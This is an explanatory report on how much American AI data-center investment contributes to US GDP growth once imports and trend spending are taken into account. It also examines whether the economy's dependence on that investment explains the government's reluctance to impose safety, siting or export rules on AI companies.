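# AI Investment, Economic Growth and the Reluctance to Regulate AI

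## The claim that AI investment holds back AI regulation

Since 2025 a handful of American technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on buildings, chips and power equipment for artificial intelligence, and economists have credited that spending with a large share of US economic growth. In the same period President Donald Trump has opposed most proposals for binding rules on AI companies. Many commentators connect the two, arguing that governments hesitate to constrain an industry their economic growth depends on.

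In September 2026, Trump was calling concerns about AI a "hoax", a position that the economist Paul Krugman considered wildly unpopular. In *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, Krugman (2026) argued that Trump took this position because he "needs" an AI boom. In his account, tariffs had raised consumer prices while job growth stayed weak, the war with Iran had pushed diesel above $6 a gallon, and AI was the one thing that still seemed to be going right, because it brought investment and supported share prices. Krugman is a harsh critic of Trump, and the essay is an outsider's reading of Trump's motives.

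Critics of the industry make a somewhat different version of the claim. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats the link between AI and prosperity as a narrative that helps to defeat regulation. In this narrative, AI is inevitable and essential to the economy, so rules are needless friction. Officials can use this argument whether or not anyone in government fears losing growth. Growth dependence, by contrast, is a government's actual reliance on AI investment for growth, tax revenue or high asset prices, and it can exist even if officials never mention it.

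### Who spends, and on what

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that own and rent out very large data centers. They record it as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. After the October 2026 earnings reports, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the planned 2026 capex of five companies at up to $828 billion. The five are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI and accounts for up to $88 billion of the total. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year.

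The plans of the four largest grew during the year, as a tally by the industry commentator Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, shows:

| Company | 2026 capex plan, as of January | 2026 capex plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
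| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

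The three largest costs of a data center are the servers, the building and the networking equipment, according to the research group Epoch AI. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centers. The servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, compared with seven to 40 years for the data centers. Much of the money therefore buys equipment that a company must replace within a decade to keep its capacity.

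Capex is a rough guide to AI investment in the United States. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen point out that the figures miss some of the data center capacity that hyperscalers lease from others and include spending unrelated to AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, for example, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Some of the building also happens abroad, and Epoch AI uses a US share of about 70%.

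Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Some belong to a hyperscaler, while others use revenue and investors' money to rent computing power from one. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private funding round in May 2026, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, describes the labs as commercially fragile because they need the market's continued confidence. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* calls the newer partnerships between hyperscalers and AI developers a "mutual dependence". Chip makers supply both hyperscalers and labs. Nvidia sells processors and networking equipment for AI data centers, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

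The companies that spend the most on AI are not always the ones that a rule on AI models would bind. A legal duty on OpenAI or Anthropic would affect a hyperscaler's construction budget mainly by changing how much computing power the lab wants to rent. A duty on Google would affect Google's own construction budget directly, because it trains frontier models in its own data centers.

### Who makes the rules, and which rules

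The White House, Congress and the states appear throughout the debate. The White House issues executive orders and directs federal agencies. Trump, for example, repealed an order by President Joe Biden that set guardrails on AI within the federal government, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*. Congress can pass national rules and override state laws, a power called preemption. In mid-2025 it was considering a bill to stop the enforcement of state AI regulations for ten years. The states write their own AI laws and, with local governments, decide much about where data centers go.

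"Regulating AI" can mean quite different things, and the growth argument bears on them differently:

- Safety rules are legal duties on AI developers to disclose, test, report, undergo audits or limit what they build or release.
- Siting rules are local or state limits on where and how companies build data centers and supply them with power and water.
- Chip export controls are federal limits on which foreign buyers may obtain advanced chips.

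A siting rule can stop a construction project. An export control reduces a chip maker's foreign sales but doesn't restrict domestic construction, and may even free up chips for it. Safety rules are the hardest to classify because they range from requiring a developer to publish a document to requiring it to withhold a product. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, outlines three sets of duties for frontier developers: to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, to protect their models from theft, and to give information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on the models.

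### Growth, and shares of growth

The economic half of the claim rests on gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020), a leaflet from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the US figures, gives the standard formula:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumer spending. I is investment, which covers business spending on buildings and equipment, additions to unsold inventory and purchases of new homes. G is government spending, and X − M is net exports (exports minus imports). Data centers and servers count under I.

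The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms already include purchases of foreign goods, and GDP should measure only domestic production. If a company buys $10 billion of servers from a factory abroad, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion and GDP does not change. The same order at an American factory would add $10 billion to GDP. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth can therefore be gross, which includes imported equipment, or net, which subtracts it. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists must choose which categories to include. Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when computer imports rose sharply, the imports offset much of the gross investment.

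American growth rates are usually annualized: BEA states how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters. If real GDP (GDP after removing inflation) goes from Y₁ to Y₂ in a quarter, the annualized rate in percent is

((Y₂ / Y₁)⁴ − 1) × 100

In BEA's worked example, real GDP rises from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion, which is 1.0% in the quarter and 4.0% at an annual rate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives the latest annual rate as 4.3%, so output was a little over 1% higher in the summer than in the spring. BEA had first estimated 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the revision came from stronger consumer spending and from business investment partly driven by the AI buildout.

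Economists divide such a growth rate among the components of GDP, and the percentage points that come from each component are its contribution to growth. BEA gives an example from late 2003, when real GDP grew 3.6% and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points. If consumer spending had stayed flat and nothing else had changed, growth would have been 1.4%. The calculation doesn't account for what businesses and households would have done instead.

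A category's contribution to GDP growth is easy to confuse with its share of GDP. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 in a year, including $40 of technology investment. The next year, technology investment rises to $50 and everything else rises from $960 to $965. GDP has grown by $15, or 1.5%. Technology investment contributed one percentage point of that, or two-thirds of the growth, although it was only 4% of GDP the year before. If everything else had grown by $40 instead, GDP would have risen 5%. Technology investment would still have contributed one point, but its share of growth would have fallen to a fifth. If companies then keep investing $50 a year in technology, that investment contributes nothing to the following year's growth.

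A large share of growth can therefore reflect a boom in one category, stagnation everywhere else, or both. This applies to the best-known number in this debate. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that a category making up 4% of GDP accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. When growth is close to zero, the share is uninformative. Brown shows growth of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so a component that added half a percentage point in that quarter would have supplied 250% of growth.

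### The steps of the argument

Getting from investment figures to an explanation of government policy takes five propositions:

1. AI investment is a large part of economic growth.
2. A reversal of that investment would hurt the economy.
3. Governments that depend on private investment avoid deterring it.
4. Safety rules would deter AI investment.
5. Governments held back on safety rules for this reason and not another.

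Any one of these claims could be false while the rest are true. The size of AI investment's contribution to growth depends on the treatment of imports and on which spending counts as AI, but even a large contribution would not show how much harm a reversal would do. Foreign factories would absorb part of a slump in server orders, but a fall in share prices could hurt American households that have no connection to data centers. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to alarm at the spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel, neither of which was related to safety rules.

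The claim that AI investment holds back AI regulation is a theory of business influence. Political scientists say that business has structural power when governments' need for investment gives it influence, even if no company lobbies. Instrumental power is the influence that companies gain through lobbying, donations and personal access. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, which is mostly a prediction about instrumental power. Either kind of power could cause a bill to die in committee, so the outcome alone does not show which was responsible. Dependence on investment does not always prevent regulation. The Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world, but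 it kept and adapted other controls on advanced chips, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes. Politicians also depend on voters, and Krugman thinks that the AI boom has become a political liability for Trump.

Whether a safety rule would deter investment surely depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan costs little next to a $200 billion construction budget, while a ban on training models above a certain size could leave some of the new capacity unused. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also objects that most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from using it, and that much of the value may go to users, so a country that wants growth should care more about adoption than about low barriers for developers. This is a reasonable point about long-run prosperity, but it does not fully answer the worry about next year's GDP, which depends on construction and equipment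 orders regardless of who eventually benefits. If officials avoid safety rules because they wrongly believe the rules would deter investment, growth dependence can still explain their decision without justifying it.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. Officials, including David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, have openly made the growth argument, but their public reasons may not be their actual motives. Krugman mentions two explanations besides his own: the Trump family's financial stakes in the industry, which the former labor secretary Robert Reich emphasizes, and Trump's confidence that he can manage the technology himself. Competition with China and ordinary lobbying are other possible explanations. Any of these motives, including growth, would make an administration reluctant to regulate, so reluctance alone doesn't show which one is responsible. An administration concerned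 mainly with growth should fight limits on data center construction harder than a duty to report safety incidents, and its resistance should weaken when AI investment adds little to GDP. One concerned mainly with China, or with its friends' shareholdings, would have reason to shield the labs from both kinds of rules, even when AI investment adds little to GDP.

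## How much of US growth comes from AI investment

Published estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 range from roughly zero to 92%. Economists mostly based them on the same official accounts but differed over which spending to count as AI, whether to count all of it or only the part above its earlier trend, whether to subtract imported equipment, and which quarters to cover.

Jason Furman's estimate, 92% for the first half of 2025, is the highest of the main ones. Furman took BEA's figures for investment in information-processing equipment and software, removed their contribution from GDP growth, and found that the rest had grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%, as Lichtenberg reported. Total GDP had grown at 1.6%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), so the category contributed about 1.5 percentage points. The share is higher because Furman counted the whole category, did not subtract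 imports, and looked at two quarters in which little else was growing. Karen Dynan, another Harvard economist, said at the time that AI had been the main driver of growth "in a mechanical sense", which fairly describes what the calculation measures.

### Which spending to count

BEA's category is much broader than AI. Information-processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, as the economist James Knightley (2026) points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING. Software includes programs unrelated to AI. People who cite the growth figure tend to miss this distinction. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, attributes nearly 92% of growth to "AI investments", although Furman's categories cover technology in general.

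Knightley tried several definitions of AI investment for the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information-processing equipment, software and data center construction together accounted for 50.2% of growth. Computers, related equipment and software alone accounted for 44%. Even this narrower definition includes ordinary office computers, which the accounts do not separate from servers. Knightley assumes that AI explains most of the recent increase in spending on both computers and software, and accepts that this probably overstates AI's share somewhat.

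The estimated size and timing of the AI investment boom both depend on how much software investment an economist attributes to AI. US companies invest roughly three times as much in software as in computer hardware, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 104% and investment in software at 19%, yet the two added similar amounts to total investment growth (2.8 and 2.4 percentage points). Two quarters later, software growth had slowed to 3% and its contribution to 0.4 points, while computers still added 1.9.

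Some estimates also include research and development, with good reason. When OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud, the national accounts can treat the cost as investment in research, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. But the research category also includes drug trials and car design. Data center buildings are easier to identify but matter less, because most of the money goes into the equipment inside them.

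Power and networking equipment are borderline cases. In their note for the Federal Reserve, Soto and colleagues count software, computers, data centers and power facilities, though they concede that the power category includes electrical infrastructure for factories and utilities with no connection to AI. They leave out communication equipment, which data centers need a lot of, because the category also includes mobile phones and broadcasting gear. In the more recent *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) counts computers, communication equipment and data center construction, but not software or power.

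### Only the spending above trend

Companies bought computers and software long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and would have kept buying them without it. Some economists therefore extend the earlier spending trend and count only the spending above it as AI investment.

Panday and Gruenwald, two economists at S&P Global, compared spending on data center and power construction, information-processing equipment, software, and research and development with its 2011–2022 trend. They found that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than if this spending had followed the trend. Furman (2026) used the 2015–2022 trend and estimated total spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, and the part above trend at 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. So almost half of the spending was in line with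 the pre-boom trend.

The method excludes most office computers and other routine purchases without anyone having to identify them. But nobody can observe what companies would have spent on ordinary computing by 2026 without generative AI. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time, as developments unrelated to AI also move spending away from its earlier trend.

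These results are also in a different unit from Furman's 92%. Panday and Gruenwald estimate how much larger the economy was at a given time, whereas a contribution to growth is how much a category added over a period. A boom that raises GDP by 0.5% over two years adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year.

### Whether to subtract imports

The largest disagreement is over imports, because much of the equipment in American data centers is made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and companies in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

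Carpinelli and colleagues adjusted the 2025 figures for imports. In the first quarter, investment in computers grew at a 104% annual rate, while imports of computers and related equipment grew at 236%. Technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth that quarter before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points after. Net of imports, it contributed 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that its net contribution averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15% (an average of 0.37 points out of 2.5).

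Other economists who subtracted imports also got low numbers for 2025, a year in which GDP grew 2.2%. Signal Briefing's *The AI-GDP measurement gap* (2026), a summary of the dispute, lists several of them:

- Economists at Goldman Sachs put the net contribution at about zero.
- Joseph Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, estimated about 0.2 points.
- The research firm MRB Partners estimated about 0.9 points, or 40% of growth, before imports. Subtracting computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment from abroad reduced this to 0.4–0.5 points, or 20–25%.

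Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) also estimated 0.4 points for 2025, counting the effects of AI spending "through various channels", and forecast a similar amount for 2026. These economists agree that the net contribution was well below the headline figures but have not settled whether it was noticeably different from zero.

Furman's 2026 analysis assumes an import share rather than subtracting recorded imports. The assumed share is about 90% for computers, 80% for communication equipment and 10% for construction, or 75% overall. Above-trend spending was 1.3% of GDP, so about one percentage point of GDP went abroad. Furman then used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's large forecasting model of the economy, which also allows for higher interest rates in response to the extra demand. He estimated that the data center boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026,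 excluding any effect of the stock market. Because the above-trend spending began in mid-2024, this is a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

The same economist produced both the highest well-known estimate and one of the lowest. Both can be true, because the 2025 calculation compared the growth of a whole spending category with the growth of GDP over six months, while the 2026 one estimated how much larger the economy had become because of unusual spending on data centers.

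**Objections to subtracting imports.** Politano notes that economists rarely subtract imports from a single sector's contribution to growth, though he considers AI a special case because so much of its hardware comes from abroad. A fair comparison between AI and another sector would subtract imports from both or from neither. In August 2025, Renaissance Macro Research estimated that data centers had added more to growth that year than consumer spending had. Carpinelli and colleagues reject that kind of claim because consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the first three quarters, far more than technology investment did net of imports. But their consumer figures still include imported cars, phones and clothes.

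Quarterly estimates can also mislead when companies import equipment in one quarter and install it in the next. If a company imports $10 billion of servers in March and installs them in May, BEA subtracts the imports in the first quarter and adds the servers to inventories, so GDP does not change. In the second quarter, BEA adds $10 billion of equipment investment and subtracts $10 billion from inventories, so GDP again does not change. An economist who looked only at equipment and imports would conclude that AI had reduced growth in the first quarter and increased it in the second. Averages over several quarters are therefore more reliable, particularly in 2025, when companies shifted their imports around the dates of new tariffs.

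The subtraction may also remove too much. Carpinelli and colleagues mention that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as inputs that companies use up in production, which would leave those servers out of investment. The accounts may also miss part of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made in foreign factories, if statisticians do not fully record that income as an export of services.

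Carpinelli and colleagues also looked at production instead of spending, adding up the output of industries such as computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. The total is higher than their net investment figure partly because it includes the sale of cloud and AI services as well as the construction of data centers. It also includes much computing work unrelated to AI, so it is an upper estimate of AI's contribution through those industries.

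None of these figures includes much benefit from the use of AI in the wider economy. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity growth so far. Households also spend little on AI. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month.

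### Which quarters to cover

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), a St. Louis Fed study, shows how much the estimate depends on the period measured. It counts investment in information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction, without subtracting imports. According to Signal Briefing, these categories contributed 1.30 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 but only 0.48 in the third, and averaged 0.97 over the first three quarters. The equivalent categories contributed 0.81 points in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom.

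A 39% share is also cited for 2025, but it covers only the first three quarters. GDP growth averaged 2.5% over that period, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), and AI investment contributed 0.97 percentage points of it. In the third quarter alone, AI investment contributed 0.48 points, or 11% of the 4.3% growth that BEA estimated at the time.

Companies were still investing heavily in AI in the third quarter, but their spending was rising more slowly than in the winter, so it added less to growth. Meanwhile, the rest of the economy had recovered. Technology investment supplied nearly all of growth in the first half of 2025 but about a tenth in the third quarter, so a journalist could truthfully report either share depending on the period chosen.

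Revisions to GDP also change the shares. When Furman made the 2025 calculation, BEA estimated that GDP fell at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and rose at a 3.8% rate in the second. The current figures in a chart by Brown show growth of 0.1% and 4.0%, which averages about 2%. If technology investment still contributed 1.5 points on the revised data, its share would be a little under three-quarters instead of 92%.

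### The first quarter of 2026, step by step

Even within a single quarter, AI's estimated share of growth depends heavily on how it is calculated. BEA first estimated that GDP grew at a 2.0% annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. According to *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that. This is 76% of the total, close to the 75% that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attributed to AI.

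Bove also reports that consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54% of growth by the same method. Together the two shares come to 130% because other components, including imports, reduced growth, so the positive contributions add up to more than the total. When one component has a 76% share, the other positive contributions can therefore total more than 24%.

Axios reports Soto and colleagues' count for the same quarter, which uses a later estimate of GDP growth, 2.1%. Their four categories contributed about 1.18 percentage points before imports, or 56% of growth. Subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers, related equipment and parts leaves 0.73 points, about 35% of growth.

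| Step, first quarter of 2026 | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment, software, research and development | 1.52 | 76% |
| Software, computers, data centers and power facilities instead | 1.18 | 56% |
| The same, minus net imports of computers and parts | 0.73 | 35% |

So the change of categories accounts for roughly 0.34 points of the gap between the two counts, and imports for 0.45. (A little of the first difference may come from revisions to the data between the two estimates.)

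The appendix to Soto and colleagues' note gives the formula behind these contributions. In slightly simplified notation, a category's contribution C in quarter t is

Cₜ = (Nₜ₋₁ / GDPₜ₋₁) × 4 × (Rₜ / Rₜ₋₁ − 1) × 100 + (Nₜ / GDPₜ) × D

N is spending on the category and R is the same spending adjusted for inflation. N and GDP are both in current dollars. The first term multiplies the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter by four times its growth during the quarter. If a category makes up 2% of GDP and grows 8% in a quarter, it contributes 0.02 × 4 × 8 = 0.64 percentage points. D is the difference between GDP's compounded annual growth rate and four times its quarterly growth rate. When GDP grows at about 2% a year, D is less than 0.02 percentage points, and a category that makes up 2% of GDP receives a negligible part of it.

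Imports need one more step, because the official line for computers includes laptops that households buy. To estimate the part that belongs to business investment, Soto and colleagues multiply the import and export shares of GDP by a weight:

w = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods)

The weight is a rough estimate based on total trade in capital goods and consumer goods, excluding food and cars. Households probably buy a much smaller share of imported servers than of imported goods in general, and if so, the weight reduces the import drag too much. If the weight were 0.6 for both imports and exports, removing it would increase the drag from computer trade from 0.45 to 0.75 points and lower the net contribution from 0.73 to 0.43 points, or about a fifth of growth. The net figure also leaves out imported communication equipment and electrical gear, but it excludes communication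 equipment from investment as well.

The net contribution was much smaller in the previous quarter, the last three months of 2025. The same four categories contributed 0.75 points before imports, but net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Companies had spent heavily on hardware, but that quarter's trade figures suggest that most of the boost went to foreign producers. The jump from 0.14 to 0.73 points is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI construction in America was speeding up. Part of the jump may reflect when the equipment crossed the border.

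BEA currently estimates that the economy grew 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so AI's net contribution of 0.14 percentage points would be about 70% of growth. In the following quarter, its share of growth was half as large, although its net contribution was five times larger. Someone comparing only the shares would wrongly conclude that AI became less important to the economy in early 2026.

### The dispute in late 2026

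In November 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His estimate is close to the 1.18 points that Soto and colleagues' categories contributed in early 2026 before subtracting imports, and far above their net figure.

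After BEA released its first third-quarter estimate in October, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment had risen at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Business investment as a whole grew 12.7%, its fastest rate since 2020. Consumer spending grew 3.8%, so AI investment was not the only source of growth. A surge in imports of computer chips and other AI goods reduced growth.

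When BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% on November 25, Trump demanded an investigation and alleged that the change was deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). BEA's income-based measure of the economy grew 4.4%, which fits the higher estimate. A third estimate is due on December 23. The revision alone would lower AI's apparent share of growth, because a contribution of 1.3 points is 38% of 3.4% growth but 30% of 4.3%.

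Part of the revision came from investment, but by the economist Menzie Chinn's accounting, imports roughly offset AI investment's contribution to growth. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn compared the contribution of computer and software investment with that of imports of computers, related equipment and semiconductors. BEA had revised both upward, and they were about equal in size, so the rest of the economy accounted for almost all of the quarter's growth.

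Chinn's method is one of the strictest. It leaves out data center and power plant construction, which takes place in the United States and uses few imports. It subtracts imports without adding back American exports of similar products, which had reached $17 billion a month by mid-2026, according to Knightley. Some of the imported semiconductors it subtracts also go into American products other than AI servers. Soto and colleagues' method would probably give a higher number for the same quarter because it includes the buildings, adds exports and gives computer imports less weight. Slok's and Chinn's estimates may both be right if AI investment added more than a percentage point to demand and foreign factories met most of that added demand.

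Knightley's estimate lies between the two. Subtracting net imports of computers, related equipment and semiconductors from the narrower investment measure gives 36% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and an average of 37% over four quarters. Knightley lowers this to about a third to allow for spending on ordinary technology. The estimate uses year-on-year growth, which makes it less sensitive to the timing of shipments, but it depends on the price index for electronic components that Knightley uses to convert imports from dollars into volumes. That index had risen sharply. If the prices of imported servers rose less than the index, real imports grew more than Knightley calculated and AI's net contribution was smaller.

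### Which figure answers which question

The main estimates, with the choices behind them, are as follows.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 figure, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | About 1.5 | 92% |
| Patro and Rubinton | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus research and data center construction | No | 0.97 | 39% |
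| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | 0.2–0.6 per quarter | About 15–20% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Signal Briefing | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About 0 | About 0% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities | Yes | 0.73 | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Mainly computers and software | Yes | Not given | 36% |
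| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Yes | About 0 | About 0% |

The gross figures, including the 75% for early 2026, measure how much American companies increased their spending on technology, wherever the goods came from. They are useful for judging how strong the boom is, or how much business it brings to suppliers in Taiwan and Mexico, but they overstate how much of US output growth comes from AI investment.

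The net figures, preferably over a year or so, are the right ones for measuring how much AI investment adds to growth in domestic output. They put its contribution in 2025 at between zero and half a percentage point. Its share of growth rose to perhaps a third in the year to mid-2026, although Chinn's result for the summer suggests it may have fallen since. A third is still remarkable for one kind of investment. Carpinelli and colleagues make a similar point about their lower figure, since the investment behind it is only about 4% of GDP.

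Furman's 0.3% is an estimate of how much larger the data center boom has made the economy, compared with a world in which spending stayed on trend. Contributions to growth don't measure this, because without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors might have grown faster. Furman acknowledged this when he published the 92% figure.

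## What would be lost if AI investment stopped growing

AI investment can contribute a lot to growth without the country depending on it, because the same money, workers and electricity might otherwise have been used elsewhere. The loss from an end to the AI boom could be modest if other industries would have used most of those resources, but it would be severe if the resources would have sat idle.

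Furman roughly estimated that cheaper loans and electricity might have let other sectors make up about half of what AI provided in 2025, Lichtenberg reported. If they had replaced half of technology investment's 1.5-point contribution, the economy would have grown at nearly 0.9%, compared with 0.1% if they had replaced none of it.

In an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman gave reasons to adjust the AI boom's contribution to growth both down and up. Without the data centers, companies would have imported fewer chips, and cheaper loans would have encouraged more real estate investment. But the boom had raised share prices, which supported consumer spending. On balance, he again credited the boom with roughly half of growth. His later simulation with the Federal Reserve's model, which left out the stock market, gave a much smaller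 effect.

These estimates compare the actual economy with one in which the boom never happened, but officials have more reason to worry about the boom stopping. Although interest rates can fall within days of bad news, a developer needs months to plan and finance an apartment block, and an electrician laid off from a data center in Texas may not live near the new site. Other spending would take time to replace AI investment, so the loss in the first year would probably be larger than Furman's estimate of half.

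### Evidence of crowding out

Crowding out occurs when one group of buyers or borrowers takes up scarce money, workers or materials, so other spending falls. The more other spending AI investment crowds out, the less the economy depends on that investment.

Housing is the usual example. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey says that data centers squeezed out home building. Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that housing construction had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. He also points to a shortage of construction workers, which businesses reported in several parts of the country and which deportations made worse. Investment in structures other than data centers had been falling since early 2025.

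The link through interest rates is more doubtful. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen by about one percentage point in a year, and Baker says AI spending is commonly blamed for most of the increase. He is not sure he agrees, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, blames both large government deficits and AI-linked borrowing for a similar rise across developed countries. He estimates that the rise will reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Higher mortgage rates are also unlikely to fully explain the decline in home building, because most of the past year's increase in those rates came in September and October 2026, long after the decline began.

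The evidence is better for goods that AI companies buy directly. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter. Wells reports that consumer prices for memory chips had earlier risen more than 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other customers. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, data centers used over a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. If AI companies bought less, computers, memory chips and electricity would become cheaper for other buyers almost immediately.

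Weak investment elsewhere is harder to interpret. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) classified public companies by how often and how favorably their executives discussed AI on earnings calls. Companies that were positive about AI accounted for all the growth in capital spending since early 2024, while investment by the rest shrank slightly. Estevão's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) similarly describes a "two-speed expansion" in which construction, manufacturing and rate-sensitive industries fell behind.

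Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would other companies seeing little reason to invest. Deutsche Bank analysts took the second view in 2025, saying that other spending had been flat since the pandemic and that the United States would be close to recession without technology spending, according to Edwards (2025) in *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive*. If they are right, cheaper credit and available electricians would revive only part of the missing investment, and the country depends on AI more than Furman's estimate implies. The shortages suggest some crowding out, but they don't show that it amounts to half of the boom.

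### Why growth needs rising investment

Because a category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate, even a very large investment program adds nothing to growth once spending levels off. Suppose AI investment is 2% of GDP:

| Change in AI investment over a year | Effect on GDP growth before imports (percentage points) | Effect if 75% of the spending goes on imports |
|---|---|---|
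| Rises 40% | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 25% | −0.5 | About −0.1 |

The last column uses Furman's import share, which matches the proportion of data center costs that TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* attributes to imported parts.

If AI investment levels off after a 40% rise, the growth rate falls by 0.8 points before accounting for imports, even though companies are still spending as much as in their best year. To keep adding 0.8 points, they would have to raise annual spending by another 0.8% of GDP every year, or roughly $270 billion in an economy of about $34 trillion. A fall in investment also reduces growth more the longer the boom has lasted. After one year of 40% growth, AI investment would be close to 2.8% of GDP, and a 25% cut would subtract 0.7 points instead of 0.5.

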